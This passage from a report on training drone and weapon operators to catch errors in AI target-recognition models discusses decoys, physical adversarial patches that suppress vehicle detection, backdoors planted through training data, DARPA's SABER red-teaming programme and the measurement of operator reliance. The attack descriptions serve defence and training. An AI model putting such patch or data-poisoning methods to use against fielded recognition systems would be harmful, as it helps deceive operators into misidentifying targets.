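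Dolan (2025), in *Like Moths to a False Flame*, describes how decoys work at the National Training Center in California, where he trains intelligence staff. The opposing force detects radio signals, sends a drone to confirm the target and then calls in artillery. The drone stays only long enough to confirm, so a decoy command post has to match a real one's radio traffic, appearance and heat only briefly. Dolan also advises units to defend their decoys against drones and scouts, because the enemy may take the defence as a sign that the target is real. So an operator whose drone is shot down on its way to take a second look still doesn't know whether the target is real.

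The Modern War Institute notes that both sides in Ukraine rely on low-resolution video from cheap drones, so decoys need less detail to pass, though closer inspection sometimes exposes them. People can also get better at finding hidden objects with practice. In *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets* (2021), Branch, Lewis and colleagues trained people without professional experience to say whether a camouflaged scene contained a target. The trainees could also point to the target, even after seeing the scene for only a twentieth of a second, and did better when they could look freely.

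### Patterns that fool only the model

An attacker with access to a recognition model can adjust a printed pattern until the model no longer detects the vehicle carrying it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patterns on three cars, filming a side street from about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres. They put either a poster-sized print on the car's roof or strips on the ground around it, then compared the detector's "objectness" score, its estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object, with and without the pattern.

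In the street, the roof print reduced the detector's average score for a car to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. A car that normally scored 0.9 would average about 0.3 at most, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would usually not draw a box around it. In the car park, the average score fell to between 21% and 75% of normal, depending on the car and the light. At 75%, the detector would usually still draw a box around the same car. The researchers had full access to the detector, which was an older design. An enemy might not have that access to a fielded model.

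A person looking at this footage could see both the car and the print. The clue is a visible car with no box, but operators who look only at the boxes will miss it. Moving the drone may also bring the box back. Woo and Lee suggest that software could look for such inconsistencies between consecutive frames.

A missing box doesn't prove that anyone has attacked the model. Adding a tuned roof print to existing images cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%, but an untuned print also cut it to 20%, so an ordinary load on a roof might cause a miss too. Simulated weather alone reduced average precision to 34%.

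Unusual behaviour, like a pattern, can prevent a model from detecting someone. If the training pictures show soldiers only walking upright, the model may not detect soldiers who are crawling, although a person watching the video would recognise them at once.

Some patterns are much harder for people to see. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered pictures with the originals. They picked out 94.5% of the pictures with one type of patch, but only 4.2% of those with a type designed to be inconspicuous. The pictures were digital, and a change that faint might be lost when it is printed and viewed through a drone's camera.

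*Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) also measured false alarms. Viewers reported patches in about 94% of pictures with a conspicuous patch, 37% of those with a subtle one and 12% of those with none.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that small changes to a picture could mislead people who had very little time to look at it, but generally not people with unlimited time. An operator who only glances at each box may therefore be easier to fool than one who examines it. None of these three experiments used weapon operators watching drone video.

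### Tampering that leaves the picture normal

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight points at which an enemy could attack a battlefield AI system, including its surroundings, sensors, data feeds, stored training data and model. Bastian manages SABER, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that studies such attacks.

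Someone who corrupts the training data could, for example, create a backdoor that makes the model ignore any vehicle with a particular marking. The model would behave normally in every test that didn't include the marking. If the marking looked ordinary, an operator would have no reason to connect it with the model's failure to detect the vehicle.

False position data may be easier to notice because it can produce impossible numbers. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 30 student pilots flew a simulator while scripts falsified their navigation data. On one flight the indicated airspeed suddenly fell to zero although the engine was running normally. On another, the main display guided pilots towards the wrong airport, while a map on a second display still showed the aircraft's true path.

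That map was correct only because the simulator didn't let the researchers falsify it. In a real attack, both displays might use the same false signal. Pilots who practised on this simulator could learn that comparing the displays exposes an attack, and then trust the displays when they agree, even if both are wrong. A drone simulator could create the same problem if it falsified the target's coordinates but left the drone's own position correct on the map.

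If nothing independent contradicts a corrupted model's labels, only engineers can find the tampering, by examining the data and the software.

### Live opposing forces

The US Army's combat training centres keep full-time opposing forces that already use deception. The opposing force in Louisiana built a $75 device that imitates a command post's electronic signature, according to Defense One's *How one Army unit uses cheap drones and ChatGPT to train others* (2024). The opposing force at the National Training Center also uses radio jamming and AI-generated disinformation, and one of its officers told Breaking Defense that visiting units rely too much on technology.

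Drones are making these exercises more useful for training operators. *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing* (White, 2026) reports that the number of drones in one rotation at Hohenfels has risen from about 400 to almost 2,000 within a year. More soldiers can therefore practise judging decoys through a drone's camera.

In November 2025, soldiers in Hawaii faced plywood tank silhouettes mounted on Humvees and pickup trucks. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army uses plywood tank decoys in Hawaii* (2025) describes this as practice in telling real armour from decoys. Like other disguised vehicles, these may not have a tank's heat pattern, which matters if the model uses thermal images. More elaborate training decoys also copy a weapon's radar, heat and radio signatures, and Army Recognition reports that US Marines have trained against such decoys in Nevada. Before an exercise, staff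 should run the fielded model on each decoy and record its labels, so instructors know which mistakes the operators will face.

### Simulated decoys

A simulated decoy needs its own signature for every sensor the operator can use. If the developer copies the file for a real tank and changes only its name, the decoy will heat up and reflect radar exactly as the tank does, and trainees will have no difference to find. If the developer leaves out the decoy's heat signature, trainees will learn that decoys are always cold.

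Some differences between decoys and real vehicles appear only over time. A heated decoy with a thin shell might be as warm as a recently driven tank at sunset but cool much faster once its heater stops. An operator who looked again an hour later could tell them apart if the simulator calculated both temperatures correctly. Developers would need to measure real decoys at several times of day.

As with other scripted errors, the same clues should sometimes appear around real targets, such as a tank that has been parked so long that it has cooled and rain has washed away its tracks.

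### Red teams and DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) reports that, until recently, researchers had demonstrated attacks on AI systems mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the model. The security risks of AI systems in actual operations "remain largely unknown", according to the web page for DARPA's SABER programme.

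SABER is meant to test fielded systems in realistic conditions. Its red team will combine physical, electronic and cyber attacks with attacks on the AI itself, first against a self-driving ground vehicle and then against a drone. Bastian's plan gives each system nine months and four experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team must also consider effects on several sensors. A pattern that fools a daylight camera may not fool a thermal one, and operators could notice the mismatch.

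The programme measures the red team's effectiveness, R, with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so they can be added to P. The three θ values are weights that add up to one. R therefore rises when an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less.

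The programme's final goal for each system is to raise R by 40%. Suppose the weights are equal, P is 0.8, and T and C are both 0.6. Halving time and cost would raise R by about 43% without making the attack more damaging. Cheaper attacks matter because an enemy can use them more often, but slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) quote a criticism that red teams tend to optimise the efficiency of attacks without properly considering their real-world effect.

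The formula also doesn't measure whether a person would have noticed the attack. An attack that makes every box flicker and one that removes a single box could get the same R, although operators would probably notice the flicker much sooner. A training centre would need a recording of what appeared on the screen during each attack, and ideally a test of how many operators noticed it.

The Army's simulation office might be able to get such recordings. Bastian named offices within PEO STRI, as it was then called, among SABER's partners in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Results may take time, though. DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in early 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year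 contract that includes field tests.

### Attacks that work only in simulation, or only outside it

Woo and Lee's results show that digital tests of an attack can be misleading. When they inserted the patterns into existing images, the strips around the car reduced the objectness score by 86% and the roof print reduced it by 73%. Outdoors, the roof print worked better. For two cars parked in the sun, the print reduced the score by 75% and 71%, while the strips reduced it by 57% and 25%. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt the strips, whereas the print moves with the car.

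This reversal depends partly on which measure is used. By average precision, the roof print was already slightly stronger than the strips in the digital test. But a course designer who looked only at the objectness scores would have concentrated on strips around vehicles, which were the less effective attack outdoors.

Conversely, rendering may blur the fine texture that makes a pattern work, so the fielded model easily detects the simulated vehicle. Trainees would then conclude that such patterns don't affect their model.

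Real footage avoids much of this problem. The red team can film the pattern with the weapon's own camera, and the simulator can replay the frames through the model. For interactive exercises, designers can record how often the box disappeared at each angle and distance and script it to disappear at the same rates. A script that always removed the box would exaggerate the attack, since some of Woo and Lee's prints left most of the score intact. With a script, the training centre also doesn't need a copy of the pattern.

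### What suspicion costs

Operators who learn to expect deception may reject correct labels. The closest evidence comes from civil aviation. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), 30 airline pilots flew a simulator while researchers attacked three safety systems, including one that warns of collisions with other aircraft. In 38% of cases, the pilots switched off the attacked system entirely. Many said that responding to every false collision warning was too much work, according to AIN (2020). Switching off an unreliable warning system can be sensible, but it also stops any true warnings. The experiment didn't measure how often the pilots would have rejected a true warning.

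Most of the pilots thought they would benefit from simulator training for such attacks. They also warned against negative training that teaches crews to ignore or distrust alerts, and the researchers agreed.

*Position* (2025) argues that an attack that causes obvious errors limits its own influence on decisions, because people stop relying on the model. This is less reassuring for a weapon, because if a few cheap decoys persuade a unit to ignore its recognition model, the unit loses a useful aid even if the enemy never fools it again.

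The false alarms in the 2020 picture experiment suggest that most of operators' suspicions could be wrong when deceptive patterns are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 vehicles carried a subtle pattern and operators responded as those viewers did, they would notice about 4 of the patterns. They would also suspect about 120 of the 990 ordinary vehicles, so 97% of their suspicions would be wrong. The viewers knew they were looking for patches, so operators busy with other work might raise fewer false alarms, but they might also notice fewer patterns.

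The harm depends on what operators do when they are suspicious. If they reject the labels they suspect, they lose about 120 correct ones, but if they look for independent evidence instead, they lose mainly time. The Berlin experiments offer some support for teaching operators to check, since students who had met an early error kept checking the aid even as their trust in it recovered. But those students faced ordinary faults rather than an enemy, and no published study appears to have tested whether deception training makes weapon operators reject more correct labels.

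Checking also takes time that crews may not have. An operator who doubts 12% of 60 correct labels must make about seven extra checks, which take a little over two minutes at twenty seconds each. A drone crew on patrol probably has time for that, but an air defence crew under heavy attack doesn't, so its commander has to decide beforehand which labels the crew may accept without checking.

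## Measuring whether operators rely on the machine when they should

An operator who rejects more of the machine's labels after a course on its errors may have learned to recognise those errors, or may have become more suspicious of all labels. To find out which, instructors have to record how the operator responds to correct labels as well as wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise says that a test of how often people catch an AI's errors must also measure how often they leave its correct output alone.

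### What to count

The two basic measures are the share of wrong labels an operator accepts and the share of right labels they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these over-reliance and under-reliance. It warns that people who follow a highly accurate system on every decision can perform well while merely complying with it.

In an invented example, three operators each judge 1,000 labels, 20 of which are wrong, and then rate their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

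| Operator | Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | Right labels rejected (of 980) | Correct decisions | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 5 |
| B | 16 | 16 | 98.0% | 5 |
| C | 19 | 89 | 91.0% | 3 |

Operator A accepts everything and would have fired on all 20 misidentified objects, while Operator B would have fired on four. Their overall accuracy and trust ratings are identical, so an instructor who saw only the last two columns couldn't tell them apart. Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to firing on a bus and sparing a real tank.

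*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers only check whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. Operator A could pass that test. If operators without the model are right 90% of the time, accepting every label raises their accuracy to 98%.

When the model misses a target, the operator has no label to accept or reject, so the test needs to count separately how many unmarked targets the operator finds. It should also count how often operators ask for another look or refer the decision to a commander. Sometimes that is the right response, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs to make. But an operator who refers every decision is no use to the unit, even though they never make a mistake.

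Some experiments ask people for an answer before showing them the machine's advice, so that any change of mind is visible. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers still cannot infer reliance from cases where the first answer and the advice agree. This is why the West Point study's figure for rejected correct advice is hard to use.

A weapon's display usually shows the label with the picture, so operators have no chance to record an answer before seeing the label. In some trials, a simulator could hide the label for a few seconds and ask operators for their own answer first. That would improve the measurement, but it would also make operators think for themselves before seeing the label, which they may not do in the field.

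### Telling skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to give one answer rather than the other. Here the "signal" is a wrong label. If H is the share of wrong labels an operator rejects and F is the share of right labels they reject, then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

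The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling wrong labels from right ones. The value of c is positive if the operator leans towards accepting labels and negative if they lean towards rejecting them.

Operator B in the table rejects 80% of wrong labels and 1.6% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.98 and a c of 0.65. Operator C rejects 95% of wrong labels and 9.1% of right ones, which gives about the same d′ but a c of −0.15. C catches more errors only because C rejects more labels of both kinds. If a course turned B into C, the instructors could truthfully report that the share of errors caught had risen from 80% to 95%, but the unit would have caught three more wrong labels at the expense of rejecting 73 more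 correct ones.

A change in bias can also go unnoticed when overall accuracy stays the same. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) followed up the Army's virtual-reality checkpoint experiment. Soldiers again judged from a figure's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy, but in some rounds the aid also displayed an estimate of the threat. The researchers analysed data from 29 of the 36 soldiers recruited.

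When the camouflage was unambiguous, the soldiers leaned towards answering "friendly", which the researchers attribute to training against friendly fire. For figures who started far away, this bias disappeared when the display showed the threat estimate. About 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" answers for these figures were wrong without the estimate, compared with 33% or 39% with it, depending on how the display presented it. Across the whole experiment, the estimate made little difference to the error rate.

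These percentages have wide margins of error, and the researchers tested whether the caution was present with each display, not whether the displays differed. But the pattern is worrying for a weapon, because a wrong "enemy" answer means firing on friendly forces.

### Checking, decision time and trust ratings

A simulator can log what operators do before they accept a label, such as zooming in, switching sensors or calling another unit. The log is most useful when instructors compare it across conditions. If the model is worse in snow than in clear air, an operator with calibrated reliance checks more in snow. But a log can't show whether the operator took in what they saw, as the Berlin experiments showed.

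Decision time is easy to record but harder to interpret, since a slow answer may reflect careful checking or confusion. Very fast answers can be a warning sign. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, had 140 civilians search pictures of grassland for tanks, with no time limit. An aid placed icons above suspected tanks. Its only errors were missed tanks for some participants and houses marked as tanks for the rest.

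People whose aid marked every real tank but also showed false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose aid left tanks unmarked. They were also about twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. As false icons became more common, they spent less time on each picture, and the researchers suspect that they were giving up. People whose aid left tanks unmarked searched for longer as the omissions became more common.

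The two groups' trust ratings were nearly the same, so instructors relying on those ratings would not have known that one group was doing far worse.

Trust ratings have also been poor predictors of reliance in military studies. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators handled four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. They filled in one trust questionnaire beforehand and another after every five-minute trial, but neither predicted how much they used the automation. They also used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, perhaps because both levels seemed good enough when they were so busy.

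The study had only 17 participants, so it could have missed a modest link between trust and use. Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch on the automation when they reported a higher workload. A test in which the operator has nothing else to do may therefore underestimate how readily they will accept the machine's help in the field.

The West Point study compared cadets with the public in a larger sample. The cadets averaged 0.61 on a trust scale from 0 to 1 and the public averaged 0.59, but the cadets switched to a wrong answer less than half as often.

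### How many machine errors a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that an operator catches more than 80% of a model's errors, an army needs a test with at least 14 errors, and in a test that short the operator must catch them all. Someone who catches exactly 80% of errors has a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of catching 14 in a row. For 13 in a row the chance is 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit that 95% confidence sets.

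A 2% error rate produces 14 errors in about 700 decisions, which take almost four hours at twenty seconds each. If the army allows one miss, the operator has to catch 21 of 22 errors, which takes about 1,100 decisions and six hours.

Most good operators would fail the short version of the test. Someone who catches 90% of errors on average has only a 23% chance of catching 14 in a row, and someone who catches 95% would fail about half the time. To give the 90% operator an 80% chance of passing, the test needs roughly 80 errors, which takes about 4,000 decisions, or 22 hours at the console.

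Measuring how often operators reject correct labels is much easier than measuring how often they accept wrong ones, because a test of 700 decisions contains about 686 correct labels. An operator who accepts 59 correct labels in a row has shown, with 95% confidence, that they reject fewer than 5%.

The calculation also assumes that each error is a separate trial of the operator's skill. If all 14 errors involve buses seen from directly above, an operator who knows how to recognize that kind of error will catch every one, and the result won't show whether the operator would catch errors involving tanks in snow. Testing five kinds of error to the same standard would take at least 70 errors.

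Designers can shorten the test by making the model fail more often. At a 20% error rate, a test with 14 errors takes only 70 decisions, but operators who see that many errors will probably check more than they would in the field. Designers can also combine results from a whole class. Fifty operators who face two errors each provide 100 errors, which is enough to judge the course fairly well but not any one operator, because an average catch rate of 80% could mean that forty operators catch every error and ten catch none.

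### What military participants have done

The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, which compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, is the main evidence that people with military training can have better-calibrated reliance. The comparison is harder to interpret because the cadets did better in the five practice rounds. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who can't do a task have more reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill.

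The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. An instructor would want cadets to respond to this difference, but doing so couldn't have helped them here, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions. The study shows that cadets respond to what they hear about a system's reliability, but not that they can work out the reliability for themselves.

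A much larger study found that military personnel were reluctant to rely on AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system that helps select military targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The paper reports no evidence of automation bias.

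That result compares how often people approved strikes recommended by each source, so it measures which source they preferred. A person could approve fewer AI recommendations overall and still be unable to identify the wrong ones, if their bias had changed but their sensitivity hadn't.

The gap between the sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Explanations may also have encouraged more thoughtful judgements, as the study's abstract says, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether those were right or wrong. Testing whether the extra detail improved reliance would require separate counts of how often participants accepted right and wrong recommendations.

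In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that labels on video clips made no detectable difference. In 2024 they had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy act as gunners for a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about twenty seconds, in which a stranger approached or passed friendly troops. They could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed it only if they positively identified hostile intent. The clips had correct labels, incorrect labels or none.

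Correct labels could have improved trainees' decisions considerably. In the clearer version of one set of clips, the researchers' model implies that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the object was a camera. Trainees seem to have ignored correct labels that could have warned them it was a camera.

This may be because the researchers had told them that labels could be wrong. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its results for those clips are consistent with correct labels either raising the odds of a right decision by half or cutting them by a third, compared with the average clip.

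The study with the most realistic equipment was *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Wilson, Long and colleagues. In it, 22 US Army drone operators ran the camera for an hour-long mission in the simulator the Army uses for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. An aid reported the positions of armoured personnel carriers, and the operators had to confirm or deny each report. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the others.

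Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. On one question, operators with the better aid were more inclined to say they would believe the aid over themselves when unsure. The researchers recorded how the operators used the aid, but their published results cover only the questionnaires, so they don't show how many false reports the operators confirmed.

Because of the pandemic, the researchers tested fewer than the 34 participants they had planned. All the operators took part in the evening, after a duty day of more than twelve hours. The most tired operators showed the largest difference in trust ratings between the good aid and the poor one. With so few people in each group, that may be chance, but if the effect is real, results from well-rested operators would be a misleading guide to how a tired crew behaves.

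### Why the results differ

In other experiments, people relied far too heavily on much worse advice. In the two simulations reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot gave participants random feedback on their decisions about who was an enemy, and their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian ally than after identifying someone as an enemy.

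That asymmetry may explain part of the Israeli result. When the machine recommends a strike that could kill many civilians, caution and distrust of the machine both lead people to refuse. When it classifies an approaching vehicle as harmless, caution could lead them to check, while over-reliance would lead them to leave the vehicle alone. An experiment in which people only decide whether to approve strikes will tend to find aversion to the machine.

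How well people can see the target themselves also matters. The Australian trainees had video of the stranger and relied on what they saw, even when it was misleading. The American soldiers seem to have used the threat estimate mainly for distant figures. A drone operator looking at a few warm pixels through haze probably depends on the label more than either group did, and is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

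Time pressure also varied. When Gardony and colleagues added points and a small chance that any trial would end early, the average response time fell from 15.7 seconds in their earlier experiment to 3.3. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators approved some of an AI system's targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) found this hard to reconcile with the aversion in *Black Box Warfare*. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. If the reports were right, the pace of the work might explain the contrast, since someone with hundreds of targets to review can't deliberate over each one as a participant in an experiment can.

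Most of these experiments also gave people little time with the aid. The cadets saw ten pictures with advice that was wrong about half the time, and the Australians saw twelve clips after a warning. Neither group had the chance to become complacent, so their caution is weak evidence of how an operator would behave in the third month of a deployment.

### A study that could show whether simulator training works

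None of these experiments trained anyone to catch a recognition model's errors and then checked whether the training worked. A study that did so would start by randomly assigning operators to different courses. Two groups could get the same briefing on the model's weaknesses and spend the same hours in the same simulator, but the model would make errors for one group and always be right for the other. Any later difference would then come from practising with failures, not from extra time at the console or from better operators volunteering for that course.

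The test should include unannounced failures of kinds that neither group has practised, to show whether operators can catch more than familiar errors. If the first group had trained on mislabelled buses and missed tanks, the test might add a track that jumps from one truck to another.

The test should use images from a real sensor, which researchers could provide by replaying recordings through the fielded model. They should also test both groups on rendered scenes. If training helps on the rendered scenes but not on the recordings, the operators have learned to handle the simulator rather than the weapon.

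Operators should also predict, before the test, what share of the model's errors they will catch. Suppose the trained group predicts 90% and catches 60%, while the untrained group predicts 60% and catches 50%. Training would have raised performance by 10 percentage points and confidence by 30. A poor simulator might produce this false confidence, and researchers who measured only catches would conclude that the training had succeeded.

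Finally, the researchers should test everyone again several months later. Some operators will have used the weapon in the meantime, so the researchers should record who did and how often the model failed while they were using it.

Such a study would need more people than most of the experiments so far. The first unannounced failure matters most, because people become more careful once they have noticed one, so each person provides only one such observation. If half of the comparison group catches the failure and training raises that to 70%, the researchers need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The drone study struggled to recruit 22 people in total. *Black Box Warfare* shows that an army can supply far more, at least for a task that doesn't require qualified drone operators or scarce simulators.

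No published study appears to combine these features. The Berlin experiments come closest because they tested people on a kind of failure they hadn't practised. But they didn't involve weapon operators or sensor images, and they didn't retest anyone months later.

Researchers already have ways to measure transfer of training, the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. In flight training, they often compare how long trainees need on the real aircraft with and without earlier simulator practice. If drone operators normally need ten live flights to reach a standard, and eight simulator sessions cut that to six, each session has saved half a flight on average. If the simulator group instead needs twelve flights, the sessions have done harm, which is called negative training.

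Armies have run similar comparisons of how soldiers identify targets without a machine's help. Reitz, an analyst supporting the US Joint Staff, compared two groups of squads training in combat identification. Both took a classroom course and then live exercises against an opposing force, but only one group practised in a virtual environment in between. The live exercises made the final test close to the job itself. A similar exercise could test drone operators if the drones carried the fielded model and the vehicles carried instruments that recorded their true positions. The opposing force could then park buses, wrecks and decoys where the model was likely to mislabel them.

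Transfer research could also settle whether operators need rendered scenes at all. According to Dyer and O'Kane, the designers of a US Army course on recognising vehicles through thermal sights started from the assumption that trainees needed real thermal imagery, because the cues are distinctive and change as the vehicle moves. Adding a third group to the study, trained only on recordings of the model's real mistakes, would show whether operators learn anything from rendered scenes that they can't learn from recordings.

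## What flight simulators taught wrongly outside their validated range

No study has measured whether a simulator can teach drone operators the wrong response, but airlines have faced this problem in training pilots. Their simulators copy routine flight very well but are less reliable in the violent manoeuvres that pilots can't safely practise in the air, because few people have measured how an airliner behaves in them.

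### From a table of measurements to a moving aircraft

A flight simulator relies heavily on two angles. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and sideslip is the angle at which the air meets the nose from one side. Engineers measure how hard the air pushes and twists the aircraft at different combinations of these angles, and store the results in tables. Many times a second, the software looks up the current angles and calculates the forces. For the twist that raises or lowers the nose, the calculation is:

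M = ½ × ρ × V² × S × c × Cm

Here ρ is the air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area, c the wing's average width from front to back, and Cm the number from the table. The software uses M to work out how fast the nose swings, then moves the simulated aircraft and looks up the new angles.

Wind-tunnel measurements don't fill a simulator's aerodynamic tables. Foster, Cunningham and colleagues explain in *Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions* that tests without sideslip typically go just past the stall, where the air breaks away from the wing and lift drops, but tests with sideslip usually stop at the angle of attack that sets off the stall warning. The table covers every combination of the two angles, so its entries for a high angle of attack with a large sideslip have no measurements behind them. The software fills those entries by extrapolating,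 for example by continuing the last trend or repeating the last value.

Suppose a table's last two entries for Cm are −0.10 at 18 degrees and −0.14 at 20 degrees, where a negative number means the air pushes the nose down. Continuing the trend gives −0.34 at 30 degrees. If the true value is −0.20, the simulated aircraft will drop its nose much more readily than the real one, and pilots will learn that recovery is easy.

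Foster and colleagues found errors of this kind when they compared a training simulator's tables with new wind-tunnel measurements. The simulator extrapolated Cm between 20 and 30 degrees, which made the simulated aircraft too stable, and held it constant above that, which made the aircraft not stable enough. It also kept the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, fully effective above 20 degrees, although a real elevator loses effectiveness there.

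A pilot can reach angles of attack beyond the measured data with the ordinary controls. The aircraft in the study stalled at about 12 degrees, and holding the control column fully back could take it to about 25. Rough handling and an unfavourable balance could take it past 40. In a simulator, the horizon would keep moving smoothly and the instruments would still give plausible readings, so neither the pilot nor the instructor would see that the simulation had gone beyond its data.

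### High, moderate and low confidence

The US Federal Aviation Administration now divides a simulator's range by the source of its data. Its *FSTD Evaluation and Qualification for Upset Prevention and Recovery Training (UPRT) Tasks* (2018) assigns high confidence to the region checked against flight tests, moderate confidence to the region based on wind-tunnel tests or other reliable predictions, and low confidence to the extrapolated region, where it calls the data a "best guess".

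Engineers can draw the regions on a chart of angle of attack against sideslip. During an exercise, the instructor's screen plots the simulated aircraft as a moving point. If the point enters the extrapolated region, the instructor knows that the real aircraft might respond differently. The FAA accepts brief excursions as long as the instructor is aware of them.

Instructors had no such requirement to help them when several airlines began using simulators in the 1990s to teach recovery from upsets, in which an aircraft is at an extreme angle or an unsuitable speed.

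### American Airlines flight 587

On 12 November 2001 an Airbus A300-600 took off from New York's Kennedy airport behind a Japan Air Lines jet and flew through its turbulent wake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the first officer, who was flying, turned the control wheel sharply and pressed a rudder pedal. The rudder, at the back of the tail fin, swings the nose left or right, and the resulting sideslip rolls the aircraft after a delay. He pushed the rudder fully one way and then the other, until the loads on the fin reached about twice the limit set in its certification and the fin broke off. All 260 people aboard and five on the ground died.

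The wake had not endangered the aircraft. The board calculated that the wake would have added about 10 degrees of bank to the 23 degrees the aircraft already had. If the first officer had stopped pressing the pedals at any time before the fin failed, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

He had practised for something much worse. In one exercise in American's upset training, the instructor told pilots they were following a heavy jet. The simulator rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, the software disabled the controls that roll and turn the aircraft until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. It then restored them over 1.3 seconds. The pilots didn't know this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

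Large inputs worked well in the simulator because a pilot who held full wheel and full rudder while the controls were unresponsive already had them in place when the controls came back. On the real aircraft, the same inputs took effect while the pilot still expected little response.

In December 2002, six pilots tried the exercise for the investigators. In four of their attempts they used prescribed inputs, ranging from partial wheel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every set of inputs, so pilots could learn almost nothing from the exercise about how much rudder to use. The board's statement that no input could stop the roll short of 90 degrees is slightly too strong, because three of the six pilots did so on their first attempt.

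The exercise was misleading in other ways. Pilots of large airliners who reported real wake encounters usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and none reported more than 60. The simulator couldn't reproduce the sideways forces that a large rudder input causes, and its pedals moved too far. At 240 knots the real pedals should stop at 7.9 degrees, but the pilots in the test pushed the simulator's pedals to between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees. A pilot used to the simulator could therefore reach full rudder in the aircraft with a much smaller push than expected.

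### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that American's classroom course "encouraged" pilots to use the rudder to help control roll. It was less certain about the simulator exercise, which it said "could have caused" the first officer to exaggerate the effects of wake turbulence, associate them with aggressive recovery, and develop habits that would surprise him in flight. The board also wrote that the exercise might have provided negative training.

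The evidence about the first officer supports this caution. A captain remembered a 1997 flight on which he had responded to a mild wake with rapid, alternating full rudder. When the captain questioned him, he insisted that the upset course had taught him to do it. But he had attended the classroom course in March 1997 and didn't start the simulator sessions until November, so the habit may have come from the classroom. He also tended to overreact to wakes. Other pilots used the rudder too, in 11 of a separate set of 33 reported upsets, most of them caused by wakes.

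The board determined that the probable cause was the separation of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It said that characteristics of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of the upset course contributed. Two of the five members wanted the course listed before the rudder system. One of them, Carol Carmody, pointed out that investigators had found no example of unusual rudder use by this pilot before he took the course.

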